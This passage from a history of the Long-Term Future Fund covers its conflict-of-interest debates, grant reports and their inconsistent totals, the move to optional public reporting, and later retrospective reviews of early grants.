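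Another commenter asked what would happen if several managers had to withdraw. The commenter wanted more than one person to make every decision, without disqualifying applicants who knew most of the committee. Habryka had no solution, and expected that counting friendships as conflicts would often leave only one manager able to vote. This was a good reason to have outsiders available, but the draft did not provide for that.

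### Privacy, drugs and past relationships

Several people disliked how much the fund might publish. One commenter thought past romantic or sexual relationships should never appear in a write-up, because people might not apply or might feel they had to reveal private information to get a grant. A commenter who had donated to the fund agreed, especially if a two-week relationship would count.

Habryka pointed out that a manager could withdraw privately. This protects the applicant only if the manager chooses to withdraw, so another commenter suggested letting applicants request a withdrawal. Habryka liked the idea. Applicants would see the final write-up before publication and could then ask for changes or for a new vote without a particular manager.

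The fund did not name rejected applicants, so it would not publish managers' conflicts of interest with them. If a manager opposed an applicant because of an old quarrel, donors would never find out. Habryka regretted this but did not know how to fix it. One proposal was to send each rejected applicant a short explanation, including any conflicts, which the applicant could publish.

The wording caused a separate argument. One commenter imagined a conservative donor reading the small print and finding references to drugs, repeated mentions of sexual relationships, and the word "metamour", meaning a partner's other partner. The commenter suggested using gentler phrases and moving these details somewhere less prominent, and Habryka promised to make the edits.

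The donor who had objected to the two-week threshold thought such details could make readers less well informed. Other funders might have exactly the same conflicts but describe them as "important social relationships". Readers would then see the Long-Term Future Fund as the one where all the staff took psychedelics with their grantees, without learning how it differed from the others. The draft gave some support to this worry, because it mentioned drugs only in the optional addendum, as one example of an experience that can make people feel close. The mention was not evidence that any manager had taken drugs with an applicant.

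The same donor raised a subtler problem with precise thresholds. If managers have to disclose every close friendship, a friend who isn't disclosed can infer that the manager doesn't consider them close.

Habryka was uncomfortable with shaping policies around the associations they might evoke. He thought the fund could avoid most criticism by having a vague policy or none, because people tend to blame whoever shows they have noticed a problem. He would rather have a small group of donors excited by the fund's openness than appeal to everyone. He also had a practical reason, which was that more than half of the specific conflicts he knew of that had led to abuses of power, in effective altruism and elsewhere, had come from romantic relationships, and the organisations' general policies had barely addressed them. He offered to discuss the details in private, so readers could not check this claim.

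Another commenter doubted that mentioning drugs or partners would persuade anyone to donate, but thought it might put a few people off. They compared it to including one's sexual history on a CV, which might reasonably make an employer question the applicant's judgement even if it was all true. Larks thought that disclosure should give donors the information they considered relevant, and that it was a benefit if some then decided not to give. Stefan Schubert replied that this depended on what the fund disclosed, since some disclosures could put donors off for bad reasons.

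The fund could achieve both aims by publishing a policy that required recusal for intimate relationships and giving managers a more detailed private guide. Several commenters suggested something similar, and Habryka thought splitting the document was reasonable. The risk he described came from leaving romantic relationships out altogether, and a policy can include them without specifying a number of dates.

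Hamish Hobbs proposed that someone outside the decision handle each conflict of interest. A manager would report any tie that a reasonable person might find suspicious, and a board, another manager or a CEA employee would decide what to do about it and keep a private record. Hobbs said that the Australian Public Service handled conflicts this way, and that the process might take only one exchange of emails. Habryka had suggested a small external board himself, but worried that its members would have even less time than the managers and that responsibility would become too diffuse.

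### Which parts of Open Philanthropy's practice to copy

Open Philanthropy came up repeatedly because it gave money in the same field and had once published its staff's ties to grantees. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it generally stopped publishing these ties in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. It had reconsidered what information was important to share, and believed that some disclosures had unnecessarily invaded the privacy of staff and grantees.

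Larks thought the fund should not follow this example, and described the change as part of a general move towards secrecy. Larks argued that the usual reasons for secrecy, such as the complexity of the issues or the risk of helping hostile people, had little to do with conflicts of interest. This argument overlooked privacy, which is relevant to conflicts of interest. Larks's stronger argument was that Open Philanthropy mainly advised a few very wealthy people who could ask questions in private, whereas donors to the fund had only what it published. Larks compared Open Philanthropy to a private company and the fund to one listed on the stock market.

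Habryka clarified that he admired Open Philanthropy's reluctance to require recusal but did not want to copy its policy on disclosure. He planned to publish ties for a while and then let donors judge whether those ties had led to bad grants. The best feature of his draft was that it included a way to find out whether its rules were too weak, which few conflict-of-interest rules have.

### The rules that EA Funds used

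EA Funds seems never to have adopted Habryka's draft in the form he posted, but by March 2021 it had some kind of conflict-of-interest policy. Jonas Vollmer and Sam Deere (2021) mentioned in *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* that members of the appointment committee had withdrawn from some decisions under this policy. A week later, a reader asked whether the policy was public. Vollmer, who now led EA Funds, replied that he hoped to publish it soon, ideally within weeks.

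The reader asked again in January 2022. On 13 January, Vollmer posted what he called the "current beta version" and said that EA Funds did not have enough staff to finish it. This version may therefore differ from the rules in force in March 2021.

The rules covered any relationship that could seriously bias a manager's judgement or appear to do so, including close friendships, close working relationships, shared homes, and romantic or sexual relationships. A manager told the fund's chair about the conflict but did not have to reveal the kind of relationship, and a rough idea of how serious the conflict was could be enough.

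By default, the manager then took no part in the discussion or the vote, and gave up access to the document where colleagues assessed the application. Those colleagues could still ask the manager for information or an opinion, as they would ask any outside reference. If this left nobody able to judge the application, EA Funds would try to send it to another good grantmaker. If that was too difficult, EA Funds preferred to have a conflicted manager assess the application than to leave it unassessed, but the chair and the executive director had to discuss the case carefully first.

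| | Habryka's draft, February 2020 | EA Funds' rules, posted January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who learned of a tie | The other managers | The chair, or the executive director if the tie was the chair's |
| A housemate or close friend applied | The manager could vote | By default, the manager neither discussed the grant nor voted |
| A partner applied | The manager could not vote | The same default, and colleagues voted in a document closed to the manager |
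| What donors learned | Many of the ties of managers who voted for successful applicants | Nothing, unless the manager chose to disclose it |
| A manager broke the rules | No stated penalty | Advice or a warning, or in severe cases removal and return of the grant money |

In the invented case, Priya would tell the chair that she had a conflict over Tom's application, without having to mention the flat. Her colleagues would then make the decision, and could ask her about Tom's work. If she was the only manager who understood AI forecasting and nobody suitable outside the fund had time, the chair and the executive director might involve other people and then approve the grant anyway. In an almost identical example in the rules, a housemate applied for money for technical AI safety research.

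Vollmer's rules therefore reversed Habryka's approach, in which managers kept their votes and told donors about their ties. The new rules were better for decisions, because managers no longer voted on their friends' grants by default and somebody else heard about every reported conflict. They also protected applicants' privacy. But donors no longer received disclosures like those about Srinivasan and CFAR, which Habryka had wanted them to use to judge whether such ties led to bad grants. EA Funds could have preserved some of this transparency by publishing how many grants in each round involved a recusal or an exception, without naming anybody.

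The chair was also less independent than the outsider Hobbs had in mind, because the chair worked with the managers and took part in the same decisions. At Open Philanthropy, according to a later summary of its policy, the legal team reviews conflicts that the specific rules don't cover and decides what to do. EA Funds could have sent its difficult cases to CEA's trustees, who already had to approve the grants.

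Donors could not easily find the conflict-of-interest rules because Vollmer had posted them as a comment under a ten-month-old announcement. Jeff Kaufman later urged effective altruist organisations to publish their conflict policies, as the Gates, Hewlett and Carnegie foundations do, so that people worried about a particular case could see which rules applied. He found that many organisations, including some grantmakers, had not published theirs.

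Later in 2022, Vollmer's successor confirmed that the beta version was still the most recent policy. When managers were unsure about a conflict, the successor and the chairs often told them to proceed as usual, or to join the discussion but not vote. Habryka had argued for much the same flexibility in 2020, but donors no longer learned when managers used it.

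## August 2019 to December 2021: shorter reports, a changing team and optional disclosure

From August 2019 to the end of 2020, the fund made grants at a fairly steady pace, but its managers wrote shorter explanations than in April 2019, when the length of the write-ups had drawn much comment. Each round was worth about half of April's $875,150, which an unexpected donation had increased.

| Round | Money and grants | Report |
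|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | $415,697 to 13 grantees | About 116,000 characters, mostly by Habryka |
| November 2019 | $471,000 in 15 grants | Short reasons, all written by Habryka |
| April 2020 | $488,350 to 13 grantees | About 18,000 characters, by four managers and an adviser |
| September 2020 | Roughly $340,000 to $410,000 | Grants, with news of two new managers |
| November 2020 | Up to $355,000 for ten projects and up to $150,000 for one more | Reasons under managers' names |

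The September figure is an estimate. EA Funds later put the fund's 2020 spending at $1.4 million, and subtracting the other two rounds leaves $406,650 or $342,100, depending on which April total is used.

### Totals that do not add up

The two versions of the August 2019 report differ by $23,500. The official one from EA Funds gives $415,697, which is exactly what its 13 grants come to. The version that the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) posted on the EA Forum gives $439,197, but the grants in it come to only $409,197. The lists differ on one grant, for fiction by Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, which is $13,500 on the forum and $20,000 on the official page. The forum's total was therefore $30,000 too high for its own list:

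$439,197 − $30,000 + $6,500 = $415,697.

Someone may have added up the list before a $30,000 grant was removed from it. The post mentions an unnamed person who took money from another source instead, but gives no amount. The official total is better to use.

The error in the November total is smaller, and its cause is known. The grants add up to $468,000, which is $3,000 less than the stated total. The list first showed Dixon-Luinenburg's second grant as $23,000, and a reader pointed out that the text below it said $20,000. Habryka corrected the grant but not the total.

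The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) has a larger discrepancy. It gives a total of $488,350 for 13 grantees but lists 12 grants worth $552,900, which is $64,550 more. Adding a missing grantee would widen the gap. Donors who relied on these reports could not have known to within 10% how much the fund spent that spring.

### The last of the very long reports

Habryka explained eight of the 13 grants in August 2019 with help from Ben Pace, a colleague at LessWrong. They discussed the grants, divided them up, and revised each other's drafts until the text matched what Habryka thought. He guessed that the round was about 25% less cost-effective than April's, but he was still very positive about it. He warned that adding up his criticisms of individual grants would give readers the wrong impression.

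Three of Habryka's longest explanations were for grants that he might not have made if he had been deciding alone. These grants, to Chris Chambers, Jess Whittlestone and Lynette Bye, totalled $134,715, about a third of the money. Other managers had been keener on them, but Habryka had more time to write. He acknowledged that these write-ups probably represented the fund's reasons less well than the others did.

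Chambers, a professor at Cardiff, received $36,635 to take time off teaching and persuade more journals to adopt Registered Reports. Under this format, a journal's editors decide whether to publish a study before the researchers collect any data, so the editors cannot favour positive results. Habryka supported the grant but thought that requiring the format for every clinical trial, as Chambers wanted, would be harmful. He imagined researchers testing 100 treatments, each unlikely to work, and finding one that did. Editors of a leading journal who had to decide in advance would reject all 100 trials, and the successful one would appear in a journal that few doctors read.

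Hauke Hillebrandt, whose organisation Let's Fund had produced the analysis that Habryka relied on, disagreed at length in the comments. He argued that anyone who wanted researchers to register trials in advance should welcome a stricter version in which reviewers check the plan. Habryka's example also leaves out the second trial that a surprising success needs before doctors rely on it. A leading journal would have good reason to accept that trial in advance.

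Whittlestone's $75,080 grant, the largest of the round, paid for a year of research on AI policy at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. The other managers relied mainly on their trust in her judgement, which they had seen in her years of work for effective altruist organisations. Habryka reviewed two of her papers and her blog, then added a long critique of an article by the directors of the centre and a sister organisation. He worried that their efforts to reconcile people concerned with AI's immediate effects and those concerned with its long-term risks might do more harm than good. Whittlestone replied that much of this could be a failure of communication and offered to discuss it.

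His arguments were interesting, and the people he criticised could answer them. But donors learned far more about one manager's reservations than about why the others had supported the fund's largest grant.

The managers did not have time to investigate AI Safety Camp fully before granting it $41,000. In April, Habryka had wanted to talk to the organisers before supporting the camp again, but they reapplied sooner than he expected and he never had the conversation. After approving the grant, he discovered that some of the feedback he had used was about a different event. He promised not to fund another camp without investigating it properly. In November he contacted more past participants, heard mostly good things, and recommended $29,000 for a camp in Toronto.

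### Paying for a novel about existential risk

Dixon-Luinenburg had spent two years writing a 1.2-million-word fan fiction on effective altruist themes, mostly while working full time. She now wanted to try writing an original novel about existential risk, which she expected to take about a year. She asked for three months' support to write an outline and some chapters and to find out whether full-time writing suited her.

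Habryka expected the grant to surprise people and gave it one of his fullest defences. He thought fiction was better than essays at giving a community shared goals and vocabulary, and at showing how to reason, because readers can watch characters do it. It is worse for weighing evidence or defining terms precisely. He cited Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, Ayn Rand's influence on free-market politics, and Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, which many people credit with inspiring the Royal Society. He trusted Dixon-Luinenburg because people whose taste he respected had learned from her fiction, and because he had seen her run difficult projects. He worried mainly that she would lose motivation, or that the book would be enjoyable without helping anyone understand the issues.

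She had already written a lot without pay. Habryka answered that people should not go unpaid just because they would do valuable work for free, and that money would help with the parts she enjoyed less, such as editing.

Ben West, a forum commenter, agreed that some novels had changed the world but guessed that most had almost no effect. He asked what success would look like, and suggested aiming for a place on an influential reading list, just as *Ender's Game* is on some military ones. He also asked why *Crystal Society*, a novel directly about AI alignment, had brought in so many fewer researchers than the Harry Potter story. He was right to ask, because all of Habryka's examples were successes, and a funder considering a new book needs to know how often similar books fail. Habryka promised a proper answer within days, then postponed it until after a team retreat, and then postponed it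 by about another two weeks because he was in the middle of two grant rounds.

In November the managers gave Dixon-Luinenburg another $20,000 after seeing promising drafts, and advised her to look for other funders next. Starting with a three-month grant was a sensible way to limit the risk. But the second grant brought the fund's commitment to $40,000, and the one-paragraph explanation did not address West's questions.

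### Roam Research: charity for a start-up

In August 2019, the fund gave $10,000 for general running costs to Roam Research, a company that made a note-taking application. Alex Zhu, who recommended the grant, disclosed that the company's chief executive, Conor White-Sullivan, was a friend and former housemate. Zhu had at first doubted that Roam would ever have active users, but changed his mind as the product improved. A researcher at MIRI reported that the note-taking method behind Roam had doubled his productivity.

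By November many researchers were using Roam, and the managers added $20,000. They decided this would be their last grant to Roam, because a company with a popular product could look for investors. White-Sullivan soon told Habryka that Roam had raised its first investment, partly because the fund's money had given it time to do so.

The managers had judged the company's prospects correctly, but it is harder to say whether the grant was a good use of charitable money. The fund took no share in Roam, so donors could benefit only through better research, and the evidence for that was testimonials. Roam's success with investors also suggests that an investor might have supplied $30,000 a little earlier. In December 2020 one of the managers saw little reason to invest in companies, even where the law allowed it, because shares would tie up money that could do more good as grants.

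A commenter on the November report worried more about organisations that wanted to stay charities, because the fund seemed to support very small projects and then leave, while several middle-sized groups had only irregular support from large donors. Habryka wanted the fund to pay for the first stage and then hand successful projects to bigger funders. He agreed with Larks that giving money to well-known organisations was a mild "tax" on donors who hoped to reach projects they could not find themselves. But in the next round, 80,000 Hours, MIRI and the research organisation Rethink Priorities together received $268,200, nearly half of the listed total.

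### Why the long write-ups stopped

Habryka first mentioned cutting back on write-ups in the discussion of the August 2019 report. He said he might spend less time on the next ones and more on finding out how past grants had gone, because he had come to think this mattered more.

In November he gave a more practical explanation, that restructuring and other extra work had taken up the managers' time. He offered short reasons and promised detailed ones within a few weeks, but they had not appeared by April 2020. He said the pandemic had upset his plans, but added that he had decided to spend less time on the fund because he had "become less excited" about how much more good it could do. He hoped to explain why, and gave only a 40% chance that he would produce longer write-ups for the April 2020 round or the next one.

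Somebody asked about this in December 2020, when the managers answered questions on the EA Forum for four days. Habryka asked for a few more days to reply properly. When a reader reminded him later, he said he had written a "long rant" for his colleagues that was far from publishable, and had given up trying to edit it because the fund kept changing. By then he was more excited about the fund than he had been for a long time.

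Elsewhere in the thread, he said he thought there had been pressure towards safer grants, which had greatly reduced the fund's expected value and was one reason he had become less involved. He particularly regretted Zhu's departure because Zhu had been willing to support riskier projects. In August 2019, he had also complained that he could only choose among the applications that arrived. For almost every grant, he had ideas about how the applicant could do better, and he could think of projects he would rather have funded, but he had no time to help create them.

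The long write-ups depended on one volunteer who believed in the grants enough to spend many evenings defending them. When he lost some of that enthusiasm, nobody else took on the job. When EA Funds later launched a public database of its grants, it described the reports as excellent but time-consuming.

The shorter reports had some advantages. In April 2020 five people explained their own choices, so donors heard from managers whose views they had hardly seen a year earlier. Wage justified $100,000 for 80,000 Hours by pointing out that it had missed its fundraising target and was running out of likely donors. Adam Gleave recommended $55,000 for Dan Hendrycks to build a test of whether language models could predict human moral judgements, and warned that researchers might mistake good results for proof that they had solved the problem of teaching AI human values. Vollmer recommended $17,000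 for Pablo Stafforini to begin an encyclopedia of effective altruism, and gave a 35% chance that somebody would maintain it well in the long term, a claim that donors could check later, unlike much of the August report.

Habryka's earlier openness also proved useful. In April 2019 he had given Metaculus less than half of what it asked for because nobody worked on it full time. A year later, Tamay Besiroglu was working on it full time, and Habryka recommended another $65,000.

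### Did the grants become too safe?

A forum commenter named Linch suspected that they had. Linch found no obviously bad grants in the three reports from 2020, and only one to disagree with at all confidently. Linch found this a little worrying because the fund existed to find opportunities that ordinary donors could not judge. If the managers were using private knowledge to choose well, some of their choices should look wrong to outsiders. Several grants from April 2019 had looked wrong to Linch at the time but now seemed good.

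Linch compared the fund with Open Philanthropy, which let its grantmakers spend up to 10% of their budgets on projects its leaders were not convinced by. The fund had gone further in April 2019, letting each manager direct 15% of the budget unless a colleague objected. By December 2020 the managers were instead averaging their scores, on the same scale from −5 to +5, and an application needed an average of 2.5.

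Vollmer thought this still allowed an excited minority to get its way. With five managers, two scores of +5 and three of +1 give an average of 2.6, which is just enough. But one enthusiast cannot do it without a lot of help. If one manager gives +5, the other four have to average

(5 × 2.5 − 5) ÷ 4 ≈ 1.9.

If one manager loved a project, three found it odd enough to score −1, and one scored it 0, it would average 0.4 and fail. Under the earlier method, its supporter could have funded it. The voting rule could therefore have made the fund more cautious even if the managers' tastes hadn't changed. Vollmer called the system close to ideal, but thought the threshold might be slightly too high.

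Gleave gave three reasons for making grants that donors could understand: accountability usually makes organisations work better, donors reasonably give less when they cannot see what they are paying for, and a fund that newcomers can trust may help the community grow. He also admitted that his taste was more conservative than that of some others in the field. He and Vollmer both liked one solution, which was to split the fund into one part for speculative grants and another for established organisations whose work was easier to explain.

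One of the managers said that complaints about the fund taking too much risk were about twice as common as complaints about it taking too little, and considered the fund close to neutral on risk. That manager expected most projects to have no effect on the long-term future, so rejecting them could look like caution even when it was simply a judgement of their value. The managers could not be sure, because they rarely learned what became of the projects they turned down.

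Linch's impression was one reader's, and Habryka was not a neutral witness, since he had written most of the explanations for the unusual grants of 2019. But Habryka had seen the decisions from inside the fund, and he and Vollmer agreed on the direction of the problem, if not its size. They drew different lessons from the April 2019 round. When someone asked about the fund's biggest mistakes, Vollmer answered that some of that round's grants had not been good and that the critics had been partly right. He did not name the grants, to avoid harming the recipients.

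### What the fund was for, and who could refuse a grant

In August 2019 CEA refused the revised grant for Lauren Lee because it fell outside the fund's historical scope, and the managers spent part of that autumn discussing what the scope should be. The grants they made suggest that it changed little. In August they included $23,000 for Bye to coach about 100 people in effective altruism on their productivity. In November the fund gave $40,000 to Damon Pourtahmaseb-Sasi, a therapist, to offer cheaper sessions to people working on humanity's future and to move to California, nearer to potential clients. CEA was evidently willing to fund support for people's wellbeing when the grantee provided it to many people.

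The managers' preferences changed more. In December 2020 Asya Bergal, who had joined that year, was generally unexcited by projects to help community members improve themselves. Bergal also doubted the value of improving science in general, unless doing so particularly helped to reduce existential risk. Chambers's grant would have been difficult to justify by that standard. Bergal did not expect to fund work on climate change either, because the area already attracted a lot of money and climate change seemed unlikely to threaten humanity's survival directly.

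Many donors had not understood this. In a survey, some were disappointed that the fund did not work on climate change, and others were surprised by how much of its money went to AI. Gleave considered unclear messaging the fund's biggest mistake. The managers had rewritten the fund's page to mention "especially potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence and pandemics", and EA Funds had added a separate climate fund.

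One critic still found the new wording misleading. By the critic's count, AI had received more than half of all the money, about 19 times the $114,000 that pandemics had received in five grants. Even forecasting and rationality training had received more than pandemics. Open Philanthropy, by comparison, had spent about $1.50 on AI for every dollar on biosecurity. The page did describe the fund's priorities accurately, but only 1,500 words down.

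Vollmer replied that the page also had to attract applicants, and that playing down pandemics would bring in even fewer proposals on a subject the managers wanted to support. Another reply was that a description of past spending could soon be wrong, because one excellent biosecurity organisation might take most of the next round. Neither point justified letting donors think the two subjects received similar amounts. A dated breakdown of past grants near the top of the page would have corrected this impression, and the managers could have invited biosecurity proposals in the next sentence.

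CEA could still refuse any recommendation because its charitable status restricted what it could fund, mainly by ruling out political campaigns. One of the newer managers had not seen a refusal in two rounds and knew of only a handful before that. Refusals also mattered less because the managers could pass an application to private donors if the applicant agreed. In August 2019 they had recommended another $150,000 for CFAR, and a private donor offered to fund the grant before CEA had finished its checks.

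### A new team and a larger budget

Zhu left in early 2020. Gleave, a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley, took part in the April round on trial and then became a permanent manager. Bergal, a researcher at AI Impacts, joined by September. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) explained that it had looked for people with a background in AI safety because it expected more good applications in that field and had lost Zhu's knowledge of it. This made sense for a team short of time, but it also let the critic of the fund's page ask why nearly all the managers came from AI if pandemics mattered as much.

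In its review of 2020, CEA compared its new relationship with EA Funds, now under Vollmer, to the one it had with 80,000 Hours. CEA's executive director no longer had authority over the fund, but CEA's trustees did.

Vollmer thought the fund might give away $15 million a year by 2025, and he wanted it to start new organisations as well as choose among applications. He was considering a full-time grantmaker to support the volunteers. He preferred several small committees to one big one because each additional member made coordination harder. He was unsure whether EA Funds should focus on grantmaking, since other funders were expanding.

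The November 2020 round had already strained the team. The version of the report that Habryka published on the AI Alignment Forum records three times as many applications as the previous round, and twice as many good ones. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) lists up to $55,000 for David Bernard to test how quickly forecasts of a project's impact become less accurate over longer periods, and up to $150,000 for Richard Ngo's doctorate on how the development of human intelligence might resemble that of advanced AI. The managers also renewed their support for Robert Miles's videos, which some critics had dismissed in 2019.

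In December 2020 the fund had about $315,000 left, and one manager's best guess was that it could spend $2 million over the following year without lowering its standards. But between November and the start of April 2021 the managers made 27 grants worth $1,650,795, more than in all of 2020, and EA Funds now expected the fund to spend $3 million to $8 million in 2021. It hoped to recover up to $220,000 of the grants already made, and had asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder in the field, for $1 million to $1.5 million.

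The average grant was now about $61,000, up from $32,000 in August 2019. It was similar at the end of 2021, when the December report listed about $2.1 million in grants to 34 recipients.

Bergal had become chair by then, with Gleave and Habryka as the other permanent managers. Wage and Toner were no longer on the regular team, so Habryka was the only member left from the original 2018 committee. The fund was also trying out temporary "guest" managers (Long-Term Future Fund, 2021). Three permanent members could agree more quickly than five, and guests could bring knowledge that the three lacked. But the team now depended on Habryka for much of what it knew about the reasons for the fund's early grants.

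### November 2021: grantees may opt out of public reports

On 13 November 2021, Bergal and Vollmer (2021) announced in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* that applicants to any of the funds could ask for a grant without a public report. They said this would very rarely affect decisions about individuals and new organisations, but might slightly lower an established organisation's chance of success. If the managers were uncomfortable using donors' money for a private grant, they might ask the applicant's permission to send the proposal to private donors or another large funder.

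The funds had already published anonymous reports before the announcement, and the report on the July 2021 round also treats publication as optional. The announcement openly offered privacy to everyone who applied.

Devon Fritz objected in the comments and asked for the reasons. Bergal answered that several people had told the managers they were not applying because they did not want a public report. Someone might worry about future employers, or need money for mental health support and not want strangers to know. Bergal wanted the fund to become the usual place for individuals and new organisations to seek money, and thought funding more people was worth the loss of transparency.

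What such applicants feared had already happened in 2019, when the managers published personal details from Lee's application and an anonymous forum user ridiculed them. An established charity can survive that kind of attention, but someone looking for a first job in the field may not want to risk it. Bergal did not say how many people had been put off applying or how good their projects were, so outsiders could not judge how much the change would help.

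As a compromise, Fritz proposed that the fund publish the purpose and amount of private grants without naming anyone, for instance by reporting that it had spent $100,000 on mental health support in a quarter. Fritz doubted that such spending was among the best ways to improve the long-term future and would be less likely to donate because of it, while other donors might be more likely to. Donors could not take the grants into account without knowing that they existed. Bergal liked the idea and guessed that most grantees would accept it, but did not want to publish even a broad description of a grant if the grantee objected.

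Fritz's proposal was better than the policy. The risk to a grantee usually comes from being named, while donors mostly need to know what their money pays for. In a small field even a vague description might identify somebody, but the managers could have reported several grants as a single total. They could also have sent every private grant to a private donor who was free to ask questions. In April 2022 Caleb Parikh, who had just taken over EA Funds, told another worried donor that it referred private grants to private funders. According to the announcement, this would happen only in cases that made the managers uncomfortable.

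Parikh added that the funds were mostly for donors who were happy to rely on the managers' judgement. A commenter later pointed out that Giving What We Can was recommending the funds to "most people", who had no way of knowing whether that judgement was good. Such donors had depended on other people to read the reports and complain, as forum users had done in 2019. The fund's conflict-of-interest rules did not require public disclosure either. If a manager's friend received a grant and chose to keep it private, donors would not learn about the grant or the friendship, and only the managers, their director and CEA would be able to object.

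## 2021 to 2026: how the early grants and the fund's practice were later judged

In August 2019 Habryka hoped to spend less time explaining grants and more time finding out how they had turned out. The first public review came from outside the fund in June 2021, when Nuño Sempere rated the recommendations from November 2018 and April 2019 in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. By then, the recipients had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done such a review.

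Ozzie Gooen, who was working with Sempere on ways to evaluate effective altruist projects, had suggested the review. Gooen had received $90,000 in those two rounds. Sempere set aside five grants totaling $195,000, presumably including Gooen's, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

### What Sempere counted as success

Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each remaining grantee, aiming for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He contacted few people, partly to save time and partly because he and Gooen wanted to know how much an outsider could learn this way. He counted a grant as successful if the grantee had done what the write-up described, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

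| Result | Grants | Money | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. Leaving out the six that Sempere could not judge raises this to 11 of 17, or 65%. He wrote of a success rate of 30 to 40% and did not explain why it was lower. He found the rate disappointing at first, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

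The six unknowns had received more than a third of the money. Sempere was at first inclined to treat silence as failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that a few people had produced work without publishing it, or had put it where a quick search would miss it.

One forum commenter thought that so many good results in the table meant the fund was too cautious. Another noticed that, among the grants with enough information, about as many had beaten expectations as had fallen short, and took this as a sign that the managers were good at predicting success.

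A low success rate is encouraging only if the fund is backing long shots that do enormous good when they work. Suppose a reliable project succeeds nine times in ten and does 1 unit of good when it succeeds, for an average of 0.9 units. A long shot that succeeds one time in twenty does more good on average only if success does more than 18 units. Sempere's categories cannot show whether any grant did that much good, because he compared each project with the goals in its write-up. One commenter pointed out that a single grant could have produced 99% of the benefit. Another wanted a separate category for extraordinary successes and suggested that Roam, which the fund supported later in 2019, might belong in it. Sempere agreed that he needed more categories, and said that ignoring total value was one of the things he liked least about his review.

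His most useful finding was that people with experience of the work they applied to do had done much better than the others. Individual researchers had mostly produced visible results, and organisers of conferences and workshops had generally held the events. Gooen, who read the full version, found few surprises and noted that people who had already done something valuable went on to do more. This supports Habryka's preference for applicants with a track record. But people who were already doing good work for free might have continued without a grant, so funding the safest applicants may make the least difference.

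### Why most of the verdicts stayed private

Sempere wrote an assessment of each grant and showed the document to some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found it at least somewhat useful. Sempere (2021), in *Measure is unceasing*, described five ways he could have published it:

1. every evaluation, including the negative ones;
2. everything except the most embarrassing evaluations, with a summary;
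3. only the positive evaluations, with a summary;
4. two evaluations, one of a fairly public figure and one of somebody who had given permission, with a summary;
5. only the summary.

Sempere chose the fourth option as the least risky. A researcher who had produced nothing might already feel bad about it, and a public verdict could make other people treat that person worse. Most grantees had probably taken a reasonable gamble that failed. His own judgements were also speculative, and a mistake could badly harm the person concerned. He thought organisations and public figures were generally fair targets. He was unsure whether evaluators should let people respond before publication, since replies could correct mistakes but collecting them would take a lot of extra work.

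These are good reasons to protect individuals, especially from a reviewer who had not spoken to most of them. But readers could not check Sempere's ratings, and the fund had already published its hopes for these people by name. One grantee from 2019 offered to let him publish that evaluation. He could have asked every grantee for permission, although those who had done well would have been more likely to agree.

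Readers can infer two of Sempere's individual ratings from his totals, which he may not have intended. Tessa Alexanian's biosecurity meeting, Catalyst, received $26,250, the only amount in either round that ends in 250. Only one of his totals ends the same way, so if he used the published amounts, he judged Catalyst to have been as successful as expected. By the same reasoning, the $4,500 AI safety meeting from November 2018 was among the six grants that exceeded expectations. Both ratings are favourable, but with a different set of grants, readers could have identified a failure in the same way.

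CFAR's $150,000 grant does not fit into any of the four rated categories once Robert Miles's $39,000 is subtracted from the first. Sempere must therefore have either found too little information about CFAR or excluded it because of a conflict of interest. Donors learned nothing from the review about the outcome of the largest grant of the two rounds, which was also one of the most disputed.

### What grantees achieved and what the money caused

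The two evaluations Sempere published covered Miles's videos and the Moscow community centre. In the two years since his grant, Miles had made nine videos with roughly 963,000 views in total. They averaged 107,000 views each, compared with about 20,000 before the grant. Sempere assumed one grant a year and put the cost at 7 cents a view; two grants of $39,000 each would make it 8 cents. He rated the grant more successful than expected.

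The critic who had called the videos unsuccessful in 2019 was wrong at least about their reach. The fund cannot take credit for all of the views, though, because Miles already had an audience, and supporters were giving him about $12,000 a year through Patreon. Sempere thought that even 30 cents a view would be cheap, but he did not know whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors, which was the purpose of funding them. The managers were satisfied enough to grant Miles $121,575 in the third quarter of 2023 for a year of videos and podcasts and for a community to help newcomers get involved.

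The grant to Kocherga, the Moscow centre, kept it open, but the fund learned little about how much good the centre did. Vyacheslav Matyuhin told Sempere that the $50,000 had sustained it until 2020, when it became financially independent. It then moved online, and in 2021 it held 8 to 12 events a week, with 100 to 120 registrations. The EA Meta Fund had already turned the project down, so the centre might well have closed without this grant. Sempere, who found it hard to assess as a non-Russian, rated it as successful as expected but thought the case for its impact was about as strong as it had been three years earlier.

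Mikhail Yagudin had intended 69% of the olympiad book sets for contestants at the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in Saint Petersburg. According to Herzen University, which hosted the closing ceremony, the pandemic pushed the contest online. The organisers could no longer hand out the sets in person, a problem nobody had raised in 2019, although Yagudin could have posted them. By then a private donor, not the fund, was paying for the books.

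The fund's contribution to the later work of Alex Turner and Metaculus is easy to overstate. Turner was already publishing original research when he applied. The grant paid for time away from teaching, so its effect was any extra research he did in that time, and his later career is weak evidence of how much that was. Metaculus had somebody working full time within a year, as Habryka had wanted. The first $70,000 may have made that possible, or Metaculus may have found the same person without it.

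Catalyst's apparent rating has a similar limit, because a meeting can go as planned without making anyone safer. Any effect on safety would depend on what the participants later did together.

### Bergal's account of a fund that grew too fast

Asya Bergal reviewed her time as chair in 2023, as she prepared to step down. She thought the fund had been "pretty (positively) impactful" overall. It had been one of the first to make small grants to individuals, and in her view it was the only funder that anybody could approach at any time for any kind of project. She named seven grants or grantees she considered great, including the prediction site Manifold Markets and SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Of the seven, only Miles had been in the rounds that Sempere reviewed.

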